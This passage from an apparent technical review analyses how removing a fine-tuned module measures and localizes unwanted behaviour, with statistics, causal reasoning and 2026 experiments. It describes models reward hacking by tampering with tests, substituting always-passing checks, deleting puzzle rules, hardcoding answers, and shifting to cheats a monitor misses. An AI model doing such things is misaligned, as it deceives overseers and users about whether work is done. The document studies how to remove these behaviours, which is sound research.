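Zero is the natural choice for a developer who plans to delete the module, because the deployed network will have a zero there whether or not zero is a neutral value for the later layers. Neutrality does matter to a researcher who wants to explain how the intact network works, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral.

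Mean ablation, which substitutes the module's average output, instead tests whether it matters that the module responds to the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input, and notes that mean ablation removes only the deviation. A module that made the model equally likely to cheat on every prompt would therefore keep its full effect under mean ablation. The result also depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. In the example, substituting group A's average of 3 makes the model tamper on everything, while substituting group B's average of 1 makes it tamper on nothing.

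In practice, the choice between zeros and averages sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) knocks out the five attention heads that matter most for school mathematics problems in an 8-billion-parameter model, and performance drops by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that the results are similar when the average activations are close to zero, because the two replacements are then almost the same intervention. This was the case in most of the models tested, where the damage from zeros and the damage from averages had a correlation of at least 0.988 across grammatical tasks. In GPT-2, the average activations were often not close to zero, and the correlation was only 0.541.

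Ahmad and colleagues place all replacement values on one scale. Take a pair of inputs on which a component outputs a and a′. On the first input, the replacement v has the dose

dose = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of +1 leaves the component at its own value, 0 puts it midway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 gives it the value from the other input. If an exercise from group A with an output of 3 is paired with one from group B with an output of 1, replacing the output with zero is a dose of −2 on the first exercise, which more than reverses the difference between them, and +2 on the second, which exaggerates it. If the outputs were 2.1 and 1.9, the doses would be −20 and +20. The dose therefore varies from pair to pair, and an experimenter who uses zero doesn't choose it. The straight-line responses that Ahmad and colleagues found hold only between −1 and +1, so they don't predict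 the effects of such large doses.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. The replacement deletes information that the component carried, and it can also "spoof" the later layers by giving them information that is false or conflicts with what other components supply. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to those of the full model. A random value drawn independently of the input can't do better on average, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from constants. For the median component in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero, so by this measure most of the loss from zero ablation came from spoofing. It also caused 33.0% as much loss as the mean and 17.7% as much as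 a value taken from another random input.

This method fits the constant to match the full model's predictions, so on exercises where the full model tampers, the best constant is the one that best preserves the tampering. To apply the method to unwanted behaviour, a developer would have to fit the constant on harmless tasks instead. If the module is going to be deleted, the damage from spoofing counts as much as any other damage, because users will get the network with zeros in place of the module's output.

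The choice of replacement can matter much more when researchers remove most of a network. In *Through the Looking Glass*, replacing the components that a prediction depended on gave results within seven points of each other, whether the replacements were zeros, averages or values from other inputs. When everything except those components was replaced, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with values from other inputs. Zeros did better because they also deleted the components that counteracted the prediction. A similar problem could arise when a discarded module is run without the retained one, as Ward and colleagues did. If the module misbehaves strongly on its own, that could be partly because the retained adapter no longer counteracts it.

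### Resetting the parameters

A reset returns the module's parameters to their values at the start of training. It measures what the module's learning adds to the finished network, rather than what the module's presence adds.

For many adapters, resetting the weights to their initial values has the same effect as setting the output to zero. *AdapterTune* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the adapter's first matrix starts with small random numbers and its last matrix starts at zero. The adapter then outputs zero for every input, so the network initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. Ward and colleagues also start their adapters' output weights at zero.

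Setting a module to zero and resetting it to its starting values have different effects when its starting output isn't zero. Reserved neurons with random starting values would send noise to the later layers after a reset, and the noise would vary with the random start, so the result of a single reset could be misleading. Some adapters start with part of the pretrained weights inside them. Setting those to zero would delete some of the original network, while a reset would restore it. A reset also keeps any tendency the developer built into the starting values, as in an experiment that initializes one adapter to favour cheating.

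Resetting a module to its untrained state does not return the network to an earlier point in training, because the other weights are no longer untrained. They adapted to the module throughout the run, while it was learning.

### States that the network never meets

The trained module in the example outputs 3 or 1, so mean ablation replaces its output with 2, a value that no exercise produces. Natural direct and indirect effects set the mediator to a value that it would take under some treatment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore point out that mean ablation defines neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction. It can still measure a controlled direct effect, which allows the mediator to be set to any value.

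Values that each occur naturally can still form an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural combinations of two features fill a disc of radius r, copying the first feature from one point on the edge and the second from another can produce a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. They also found that three common interpretability methods all pushed a network's internal states away from the natural distribution.

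Their constructed example shows how this can mislead. A small circuit reads four numbers and assigns class A if the sum of three units is above zero:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn a B state into an A state, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the circuit assigns it to class A. But u₁ and u₂ are both zero there. The whole score of 0.5 comes from u₃, which is zero on all four natural states, so the intervention succeeds through a path that the circuit never uses on natural inputs.

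Grant and colleagues don't think every departure is harmful. A change that has no effect on the later layers does no harm to a claim about what those layers compute. Other changes have a visible effect only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the altered state still gives class A in most contexts, but a context signal between 0.75 and 1 changes the output to a third class. On natural inputs, no signal below 1 does this.

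When a module is deleted, unfamiliar states make the measured rate harder to explain, but the rate isn't wrong, because the deployed network will be in those states too. Tampering could stop because the later layers received an unusual input and the network could no longer write a working test file, in which case useful coding skills would probably suffer too. Because dependence on context can be hidden, the deployed network should also be tested on more than the training prompts. Grant and colleagues didn't study removable modules, so their results don't show how often either problem occurs with them.

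Training can expose the rest of the network to zeros in the module's place, and running some batches with the module off does this to some extent. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) builds it into the design of a network that represents each concept, such as "climb" for an aircraft, by its own vector. Training drives the vector's length towards zero when the concept is absent and towards one when it is present, and a zero vector adds nothing to the output of the layer that reads it. The paper still measures the effect of switching a concept on from zero, with all the others at zero, separately from the effect of swapping it for a plausible alternative, with the others at their actual values.

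### A module from another run

Inserting M₀, the module from a filtered run, gives the later layers the output of a working module. It is the natural choice for measuring the total indirect effect of the training data, but M₀ has to be compatible with K₁. If both runs attach adapters to the same frozen model, a given direction in the layer's output probably means much the same in both. If the two networks started from different random values, M₀'s output may mean something entirely different in K₁, which would distort the result.

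The nearest existing method is weight patching. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply it to pairs of language models, each made up of a pretrained base model and its instruction-tuned version. They copy the parameters of one attention head or one neuron from the tuned model into the base model, leave the input unchanged, and measure how much of the gap between the models this closes. Their main outcome is an internal measure, the similarity between the network's activations at a chosen layer and a direction associated with following the instruction.

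On the task of answering in capital letters, activation patching (copying activations from the tuned model) identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching (copying parameters) identified neurons in the early layers. Ablating the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are more likely than the heads to store what the model learned in tuning, and that the heads collect the signal and pass it on. They also traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads back to neurons. These overlapped with the neurons from weight patching by about half on this task and by about a third on average across six tasks.

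A component can therefore be essential when the network runs, even if it holds little of what the network learned in training. Similarly, a removed module could have a large ablation contrast mostly because it passes on what the kept weights learned. The study is only indirect evidence of this, since nobody trained those heads and neurons to be removed. It also covers only the tasks for which the researchers could extract a reliable direction.

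The method also works in the opposite direction from inserting M₀, by putting a tuned component into the base model. This is a form of denoising, so it measures a pure indirect effect rather than a total indirect effect.

### Training after the removal

Whatever the replacement, the kept weights have stayed fixed so far. A short repair phase on general data, like the one that Cloud and colleagues used, changes them from K to new values, K_R. The full change in behaviour then has two parts:

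Y(K, M) − Y(K_R, 0) = [Y(K, M) − Y(K, 0)] + [Y(K, 0) − Y(K_R, 0)]

The first bracket is the ablation contrast and the second is the effect of the repair. Suppose the model tampers on 40% of exercises with the module on, 5% right after the deletion, and 12% after the repair, which also restored some skill at editing files. The total fall is 28 points, the sum of a contrast of 35 and a repair effect of −7. Repair could instead lower the rate further, and the total fall would then overstate the effect of the deletion by including what the extra training did.

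The 12% is the right figure for a developer who will deploy the repaired network. Comparing it with a network trained without the module is fair only if that network gets the same extra training, since otherwise the repair data contribute to the difference.

Training with the module off during the main run does some of this repair in advance. When Ward and colleagues skipped this training, performance on the useful task fell almost to zero in two of six toy environments and below the starting model's level in a third environment. In their larger arithmetic experiment, skipping it made no significant difference. Networks evidently vary a good deal in how much repair they need.

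A *relearning test* also trains the network after the removal, but on examples of the unwanted behaviour, to see how easily the behaviour comes back. It measures how many examples or training steps the network needs to reach a chosen rate of the behaviour, rather than the rate itself. Two networks that start at the same rate can need very different numbers.

The difference is easy to calculate in the product model y = k × m. Joint training brought k to 1, and switching the module off gave a score of 0. Suppose a filtered run leaves k at its starting value of 0.1, which also gives 0 with the module off. If each network then gets a new module parameter that starts at 0, and only that parameter is trained on the unwanted behaviour with a step size of 0.1, each step reduces the error by a fraction of 0.1 × k². That is 10% for the jointly trained network and 0.1% for the filtered one, so the first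 reaches a score of 0.9 in 22 steps and the second in about 2,300.

The test needs the filtered run because a capable model may learn to tamper quickly even if it has never seen an example. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because removing the module may have damaged the network and made it slow to learn anything. Timing how fast both networks learn an unrelated, harmless task would help to show whether damage is the cause. Repair data need to be checked for missed labels as carefully as module-off batches, because if the repair teaches the behaviour again, a higher rate afterwards would not show that the kept weights already had it.

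## When an ablation shows that a behaviour was localized

When a behaviour drops sharply after developers remove a module, they often say that training "localized" the behaviour there. They can mean any of four things:

1. The finished network needs the module. With the module off, the behaviour mostly stops.
2. The module suffices. Attached to weights that never learned the behaviour, it produces the behaviour.
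3. The kept weights are as if never trained on the behaviour.
4. The behaviour is hard to bring back, whether by prompting or by further training.

Deployment ablation tests only the first claim, and usually only on average. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers often call a component "the" mechanism for a behaviour when their experiment shows only that changing it shifts the average output. Changing other components may shift the average just as well, and the effect on a particular input may differ from the average. Suppose removing a module cuts tampering from 400 exercises in 1,000 to 50. The removal may have stopped tampering on 350 exercises, or stopped it on 390 and started it on 40. A developer can find out by running each exercise with and without the module and counting the changes in each direction.

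Switching the module back on restores the behaviour, but this is the same comparison in reverse and does not show that the module is sufficient to produce the behaviour. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar distinction for attention heads. Restoring a head's normal output in the same prompt shows only that the damage was reversible there. A harder test is to move the output into a prompt that calls for a different computation. The equivalent for a module is to attach it to weights that never learned the behaviour.

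The third claim can't be about the values of the weights, so it needs restating before anyone can test it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that different datasets can lead to the same weights. Given a record of a training run, they replace the examples in a step with others that produce almost the same update. The new record omits the examples to be unlearned but ends at practically the same network. They conclude that "unlearning" is well defined only for a training procedure.

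A developer could claim that flagged examples never updated the kept weights. The developer can confirm this from the training code, but flagged examples can still influence those weights indirectly. They change the module, which changes the error on all the other examples, and that error changes the kept weights. This is partly why routing left the kept weight lower than filtering did in the additive model. The developer could instead claim that the deployed network behaves like networks from filtered runs. Researchers can test this experimentally for the outcomes they measure.

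### Five premises

Suppose a model tampers with the tests on 40% of exercises with its module on and 5% with it off. A developer concludes that training with the module kept tampering out of the kept weights. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The removal took away tampering in particular, and not some general skill that tampering requires.
2. The share of the tampering that disappeared is the share that the module learned, and the kept weights learned only the rest.
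3. The kept weights did not learn to oppose the module.
4. A network that never met the tampering data would also tamper on about 5% of exercises.
5. Without the module and the routing, the kept weights would have learned to tamper.

Premises 1 to 4 concern whether the kept weights are equivalent to weights never trained on tampering, and premise 5 concerns whether the method produced the result. Any of the five could be false despite the fall from 40% to 5%.

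### Damage that looks selective

Tampering requires the model to write a valid test file. Suppose that on honest tasks that call for such a file, the model succeeds 80% of the time with the module on and 10% of the time with it off. If it still tries to tamper as often as before, its rate of successful tampering would fall by the same factor of eight, from 40% to 5%. Removing the module would have damaged a general skill without changing the model's tendency to tamper.

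*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden loss disturbs the circuits downstream, so the immediate effect overstates how much the song depends on the region itself. Deployment ablation is also a sudden loss, so it may overstate how much a behaviour depends on the removed module.

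A common control is to remove a random set of components of the same size, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows that this can be too weak. For six tasks and five language models, the researchers identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each task and set their outputs to zero. For most tasks, this did more damage than zeroing a random set with the same mix of heads and blocks, which would normally count as evidence that the task depends on the chosen components. But zeroing the components chosen for a different task did nearly as much damage. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. The gap was 27 to 29 points when they zeroed individual neurons instead, so removals can be selective. Removing whole heads and blocks was much less selective, largely because the sets for different tasks overlapped.

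If a network has several modules, the better control is to remove a different one. If it has only one, the developer can test the skills that the behaviour requires, and some unrelated skills, before and after removing it. Ward and colleagues report a case where this matters. On four altered versions of their coding prompts, the network with its module on hacked at about the same rate as the starting model. There was little extra hacking to remove, but removing the module still lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

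If the other skills survive, general damage becomes an unlikely explanation. But the kept weights could still hold part of what tampering requires.

### Parts that need each other, and parts that duplicate each other

In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) discuss yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in fowl that have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in one strain and thinks it is genetic. A farmer who owns only the susceptible strain, and feeds some of the birds white corn, thinks it comes from the diet. Each has found a real cause, but there is no sensible way to divide the trait between genes and diet.

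A developer who switches off only the module doesn't learn how much the behaviour depends on the kept weights. If tampering needs both the module and something that the kept weights learned, as in the product model, removing either one eliminates all the tampering. Each part then accounts for 100% of the behaviour and the shares sum to 200%, so a 100% share for the module doesn't imply a 0% share for the kept weights.

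Partial dependence also raises the sum above 100%. In Rothman and Greenland's invented figures for head and neck cancer, the yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink, and 12 for those who do both. If the last group had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Likewise, drinking accounts for 67%. These add up to 142% because some cases needed both exposures and are counted twice. Rothman and Greenland note that such sums have no upper limit.

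Redundant parts have the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced the planning area in mice that were preparing a movement. When they silenced it in one half of the brain, the activity there quickly returned to its course. When they silenced it in both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Either half could maintain the plan and restore the other. Similarly, if the module and the kept weights have both learned to tamper, removing either may change nothing, and each would then appear to account for 0% of the tampering.

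Partial redundancy occurs in language models too. Ahmad and colleagues studied three models in which a pair of neurons carries more than half of a true-or-false judgement. At low doses, disturbing both neurons together changed the later units by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone, because when only one was disturbed, the other still carried part of the signal. Redundancy is the less dangerous case for a developer who wants to remove a behaviour, since the behaviour visibly persists, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the module had learned nothing.

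The two cases can also hide each other. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, give an example with two people, one who falls ill from either of two exposures and one who falls ill only from both together. Here is the same pattern in a network whose module and retained adapter can each be switched off, leaving the pretrained model:

| Tampering rate | Exercises where either part suffices | Exercises where both are necessary | All exercises |
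|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts on | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Module off | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Retained adapter off | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both off | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages in the last column are consistent with each part contributing half of the behaviour and the halves adding up, but they would be the same if the module alone caused the tampering on half of the exercises and the retained adapter alone caused it on the other half. Epidemiologists can't distinguish these possibilities from average rates because they see each person under only one combination of exposures. A developer can run each exercise under all four combinations and examine the results for each one.

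Some evidence suggests that the effects of removing parts roughly add up. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, zeroed random sets of 5% or 10% of an image classifier's components, tens of thousands of times. They fitted a score to each component so that the sum of the scores of the remaining components would predict the network's output. These sums also predicted the effects of new random sets well, even though such networks are full of interactions. But they measured success by correlation, which would stay the same if every predicted effect were too large by the same factor. And when two parts learned together, a small random set will rarely contain all of either one, so the result only weakly supports adding up the shares of a module and the kept weights.

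A developer can test premise 2 directly by attaching the trained module to kept weights from a filtered run. If tampering returns to 40%, the module doesn't depend on anything that the original kept weights learned from the tampering data. If tampering doesn't return, either those weights had learned a necessary part of it or the module doesn't fit the other network. The module-only evaluation takes less compute. The developer switches off the retained adapter and tests the module on the pretrained model. This requires a working model underneath, so hardly anything would be left to test in a network built from scratch with some neurons reserved for the module.

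### Kept weights that push back

Something the kept weights learned can cause a low rate after removal, so a low rate is not necessarily evidence that they learned nothing. In the additive model, for example, the frozen module drove the kept weight below zero.

Trained networks commonly contain parts that oppose other parts. In the Gemma model that Ahmad and colleagues studied, one late neuron lowered the score for the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact network, where the whole model's effect was 9.5. Unlike a constant offset, though, this kind of opposition would disappear if the signal did.

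An offset can also conceal a behaviour that the kept weights learned. Suppose they learned a push of +0.6 towards tampering from hacks that the monitor missed, and an offset of −0.6 from other examples, on which the module pushed too hard. With the module off, the two cancel and the score is 0, the same as in a filtered run. Any later training that removed the offset would expose the tampering. Comparison with a filtered run reveals opposition only when the deployed network scores below the filtered run. Detecting effects that cancel exactly, as these do, requires prompts that ask for the behaviour or a relearning test.

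If the kept weights oppose a behaviour, this is hard to detect when its rate is already near zero and can't go lower, so it helps to measure the behaviour where it is common. Ward and colleagues did this with a prompt that told their 32-billion-parameter models to look for hacks. The model from their method never hacked, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on roughly 30% of tasks. The two solved about equally many tasks honestly, which is evidence against general damage. This result contradicts a literal reading of the claim that the kept weights were as if never trained on hacks, though most developers would welcome the lower hacking rate. The result comes from one training run per method.

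### Baselines for the deployed rate

Premise 4 fails if filtered runs tamper at a rate other than 5%. If they tamper on 12% of exercises, for example, the whole procedure made the network tamper less than if it had never been trained on the data.

Premise 5 fails for a behaviour that the kept weights would not have learned anyway. The no-module run tests for this, and the unrouted control shows whether the routing made the difference. Neither adapter has a special role when nothing is routed, so in their 32-billion-parameter experiment Ward and colleagues averaged the results of removing each adapter separately.

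Training the module first and then freezing it helps to explain *why* the kept weights learned less. Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms for hacks that the monitor misses:

- The network may already earn its reward from detected hacks, so it rarely tries the undetected ones. This can happen only in reinforcement learning, where the network produces its own examples.
- The module may already make the undetected hacks likely, so they lead to smaller updates. Ward and colleagues call this inoculation.
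- The module may absorb most of each update.

A frozen module can inoculate but can't absorb, since nothing updates it. If freezing the module works as well as training it jointly, absorption isn't needed to explain the result. If joint training works better, absorption is one candidate explanation, but the comparison usually changes other things too. In their version, Ward and colleagues trained the module only on labelled hacks, then trained the retained adapter only on the unlabelled data.

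### A removal that helps by leaving a compromise

Removing a part can also improve a network's performance, though this doesn't necessarily mean that the part was faulty. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal improves performance on a task without further training. For each of four tasks in three language models of about 3 billion parameters, they scored every head on one set of examples, tried removing combinations of up to three of the ten best, and tested the winning combination on separate examples. Accuracy rose in all 12 cases, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for SmolLM3 on arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%.

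They then proved that ordinary training can produce such a head. Take three numbers u, v and w, each equal to 1 or −1. In task A, the inputs are u and v, and the right answer is 2v. In task B, the inputs are u and w, and the right answer is 2u + 2w. The theorem allows any positive coefficients in place of the 2s. The model is a small attention network with three heads, whose prediction reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs, with the same weight on u in both tasks. The correct weight on u is 0 for task A and 2 for task B, so joint training settles on 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each task. No other setting has a lower average error.

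The weight on each input is the sum of its weights in the three heads, and the best solution determines only that sum. But Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from very small random starting values concentrates each input's weight almost entirely in one head. Each head is equally likely to hold a given input's weight, independently of where the other inputs' weights end up. The head that holds the weight on u therefore holds neither v's nor w's with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Deleting that head sets the weight on u to 0, so the error on task A falls from 1 to 0 and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4.

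The theorem covers that case. The same formulas give the result of deleting u's head in the others:

| What the head for u also carries | Probability | Error on A after deletion | Error on B after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4/9 | 0 | 4 |
| w | 2/9 | 0 | 8 |
| v | 2/9 | 4 | 4 |
| v and w | 1/9 | 4 | 8 |

In the first row, deleting the head makes the network do as well on task A as one trained on A alone, but doubles the average error from 1 to 2. The head held half of the weight on u that task B needs, and training had already found the best compromise between the two tasks. Someone who tested only task A would miss the harm to B and see a perfect repair. A module for an unwanted behaviour could work the same way. For example, it might hold a general persistence that helps the model both solve hard exercises and find ways around the tests. Removing it would reduce tampering but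 also make the model worse at hard exercises, which is another reason to measure other skills.

The proof relies on a simplified model with fixed features and no noise. Nguyen and colleagues offer it as one possible mechanism, without evidence that it produced the gains in the three language models. They also don't know how much the choice of heads would change with a different sample of examples.

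### The sample is the number of runs

All four rows of the table describe networks that fit the data equally well and differ only in their random starting values. Deleting the head that carries u repairs task A in some of these networks and harms it in others. Testing one network, even on a million inputs, would not show what the deletion does in the rest.

Claims about the effect of a training method concern what happens across such runs. As *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) puts it in its statistical methods, "the unit of replication is a training run", and several checkpoints from one run are repeated measurements of that run. The right sample size is the number of prompts for the ablation contrast of one particular network, but the number of runs on each side for the policy effect, the effect of routing, or the comparison with a filtered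 run.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the random seed, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. The spread between runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

The spread between runs depends heavily on the outcome measured. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.008 in their final loss, and changing just the starting values or just the data order produced nearly as much spread. Rates of a behaviour can be far less stable. In one coding environment that Ward and colleagues had not used for training, the hack rate with the module on averaged 39.6% over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. With the module off, it averaged 9.9%, with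 a standard deviation of 1.0 points. The difference between the two rates therefore depends mostly on which run one tests, whereas the deployed rate, with the module off, hardly varies between runs.

Here is the arithmetic for three seeds of a routed run and three of an unrouted control, with invented rates of tampering after removal:

| | Routed | Unrouted |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 4% | 15% |
| Seed 2 | 6% | 22% |
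| Seed 3 | 11% | 29% |
| Mean | 7% | 22% |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Standard error of the mean | 2.1 | 4.0 |

The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ. Dividing it by the square root of 3 gives the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the mean. For the difference of 15 points, the standard errors combine as

√(2.1² + 4.0²) ≈ 4.5

With many runs, a 95% interval would extend about 2 standard errors to each side. With only three runs in each group, the standard deviations are poorly known, so the interval must be wider. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gives about 3.2 standard errors to each side, or an interval from about 0.5 to 29.5 points. Routing probably helped, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

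Suppose instead that the developer tested each network on 1,000 exercises and treated the results as 3,000 independent observations per group. The standard error would be 0.9 and the interval roughly 13 to 17 points, which is far too narrow. Adding exercises would narrow the interval further without making it more accurate. Even a thousand routed runs would leave the standard error at about 4 if there were still only three unrouted runs.

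Three seeds can be enough when the difference is large relative to the spread. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three seeds each, and Welch's test gives p-values between 0.003 and 0.008 on four measures. Those p-values depend on results being roughly normally distributed across runs, which is doubtful for rates close to zero. A test that uses only the ranking of the runs can't give p-values that low with so few runs. Even if all three routed runs beat all three controls, that ranking would have a 1 in 20 probability of occurring by chance, because there are 20 ways to choose three runs from six.

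### What the comparisons cost

In the table below, K_Z stands for the kept weights from a run with a frozen module, and K_B for the pretrained model without either adapter. The other symbols have the same meanings as before.

| Comparison | What it identifies | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-module run | Policy effect, Y(K⁺, 0) − Y(K⁻, 0) | A training run per seed | Which part of the procedure made the difference |
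| Unrouted control | Effect of routing, Y(K⁺, 0) − Y(K_U, 0) | A training run per seed | Whether the kept weights learned any of the behaviour |
| Filtered run with a module | Controlled direct effect of the data, Y(K₁, 0) − Y(K₀, 0) | A training run per seed and correct labels for all the data | Abilities that Y does not measure |
| Module trained first, then frozen | Effect of joint training compared with a fixed module, Y(K⁺, 0) − Y(K_Z, 0) | A short run for the module and a full run per seed | Whether absorption or a change in the order of the data explains the difference |
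| Module-only evaluation | What the module adds to the starting model, Y(K_B, M) − Y(K_B, 0) | Tests only | Whether the kept weights learned the behaviour as well |
| Swapped modules | Total and pure indirect effects of the data | Tests only, once there is a filtered run with a module | Whether a low rate reflects a missing part or a poor fit |
| Unrelated skills | Ablation contrast for other outcomes | Tests only | Anything about what the kept weights learned |

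Three seeds of each kind of training run, plus three of the routed run, come to 15 runs. This is feasible for adapters on a small model but hardly for pretraining a large one, so developers will often have to run the comparisons at a smaller scale and assume that the results hold at full scale.

A developer who could label every example of the unwanted behaviour could filter them all out and would have little use for a module. Clean filtered runs are therefore mostly available in experiments where researchers planted the behaviour or already know the right answers.

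Developers who can do only one extra kind of training run can use the deployed rate to choose between a filtered run and the unrouted control. If the rate is almost zero, the unrouted control is the better choice, because a filtered run would reveal little more about that outcome. If the rate is well above zero, or the outcome is a score with no natural floor, the filtered run is more informative. The tests that need no training take little enough compute to run every time.

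### When only the deployed network matters

A developer could reply that none of these runs bears on the decision to release. The company will release only one network, and that network tampers 5% of the time with the module off. Users will never encounter the no-module run, the filtered run or the other seeds, so the variation between seeds doesn't matter either. If 5% is acceptable and the useful skills are intact, it makes no difference whether the kept weights learned nothing, learned to counteract the module, or would never have learned to tamper anyway.

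The reply is largely right about whether to release this network, and the comparison runs can't replace a direct measurement of the network that people will use. But the reply supports only the 5% figure, not the contrast with the 40%. A developer who had reached 5% by filtering or by luck could say the same. The reply therefore gives no reason to call the behaviour localized, or to expect the method to work on the next network, where the spread between runs matters again.

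The result also holds only for uses that resemble the tests. Users may ask for the behaviour outright or give the network tasks unlike the exercises, and each case needs its own measurement. Later training is a bigger gap, because the deployed rate is little guide to how the network will behave afterwards. Many developers train a network further after this stage, and outsiders will too if the developer publishes the weights or sells access to fine-tuning. A developer who expects further training therefore also needs a relearning test.

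## Experiments that remove unwanted behaviour learned in fine-tuning

Several experiments from 2026 let a language model pick up an unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning and then removed a module to get rid of it. Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Riché and colleagues tried frozen inoculation adapters on nine pairs of traits. A smaller experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model used no labels and relied on giving the two halves of an adapter opposite starting values. Nobody trained the deployed networks further to see how easily the behaviour would return, but the researchers did make many of the other comparison runs:

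| Further run | GRAFT, 8B | GRAFT, 32B | Opposite starts, 4B | Inoculation adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-module run | Yes, with other differences | Yes, keeping both adapters | Yes, but 10 steps longer | Yes |
| Unrouted control | Yes | Yes | Reversed start instead | Random adapter instead |
| Filtered run without a module | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filtered run with a module | No | No | No | No |
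| Module trained first, then frozen | No | Yes | No | This is the method |

Because nobody made a filtered run with a module, none of these experiments measures the controlled direct effect of the data.

### Cheating at an arithmetic game

In the arithmetic game, the 8-billion-parameter model returns both an answer and the function that checks it. The model can cheat by substituting a check that always passes, deleting the rule that it must use each number once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detects only the first kind of cheat. Before reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model to try such cheats more consistently, which gave it an initial cheating rate of 4.7%, including 2.0% with an always-passing check.

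Penalizing the cheats that the monitor detected stopped them, but the model learned to delete the rule about using each number once, and did so on about 26% of attempts. The monitor did not detect this new cheat, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

Removing the GRAFT module lowered the cheating rate from as much as 38% to 1.6% for all kinds of cheating combined (standard error 0.4 points over eight runs). The data therefore added at most about 1.6 points to the deployed model's cheating rate. On a version of the puzzles with no way to cheat, the deployed model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, so general damage is unlikely to explain the low cheating rate.

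The unrouted control did as well on the puzzles but cheated on roughly 22% of attempts, which is the best evidence in the experiment that routing itself matters. The no-module run is harder to interpret, partly because it also used three times GRAFT's step size.

The trained models were also tested on two sets of ordinary programming exercises, LeetCode and HumanEval, in versions that allow cheating. The rates below are percentages of attempts. In the last three rows, each rate is the sum of the rates Ward and colleagues give for separate kinds of cheating.

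| Network | LeetCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| GRAFT, module on | 39.6 | 8.7 |
| GRAFT, module off | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| Unrouted control | 24.5 | 3.0 |
| No intervention | 62.9 | 29.2 |
| Module-off batches only | 8.8 | 0.7 |

On HumanEval, the deployed network cheats 28 points less often than the network trained without intervention, but less than 2 points less often than the unrouted control, so most of the policy effect there comes from parts of the procedure other than routing. On LeetCode, routing seems to account for about 15 points of the 53-point reduction, though the evidence is thin. The most common cheat was writing the expected answers into the program, which happened on 19.1% of attempts in the unrouted control and 7.6% in the deployed network. The control had only three runs, with a standard error of 4.7 points, so a 95% interval for this 11.5-point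 difference runs from about −9 to 32 points.

Another weakness of the LeetCode comparison is that the module-off batches in GRAFT consisted of honest LeetCode problems, which the network without intervention never saw. Training on only those batches left the cheating rate slightly below the starting model's on both sets of exercises.

### Cheats that the monitor never catches

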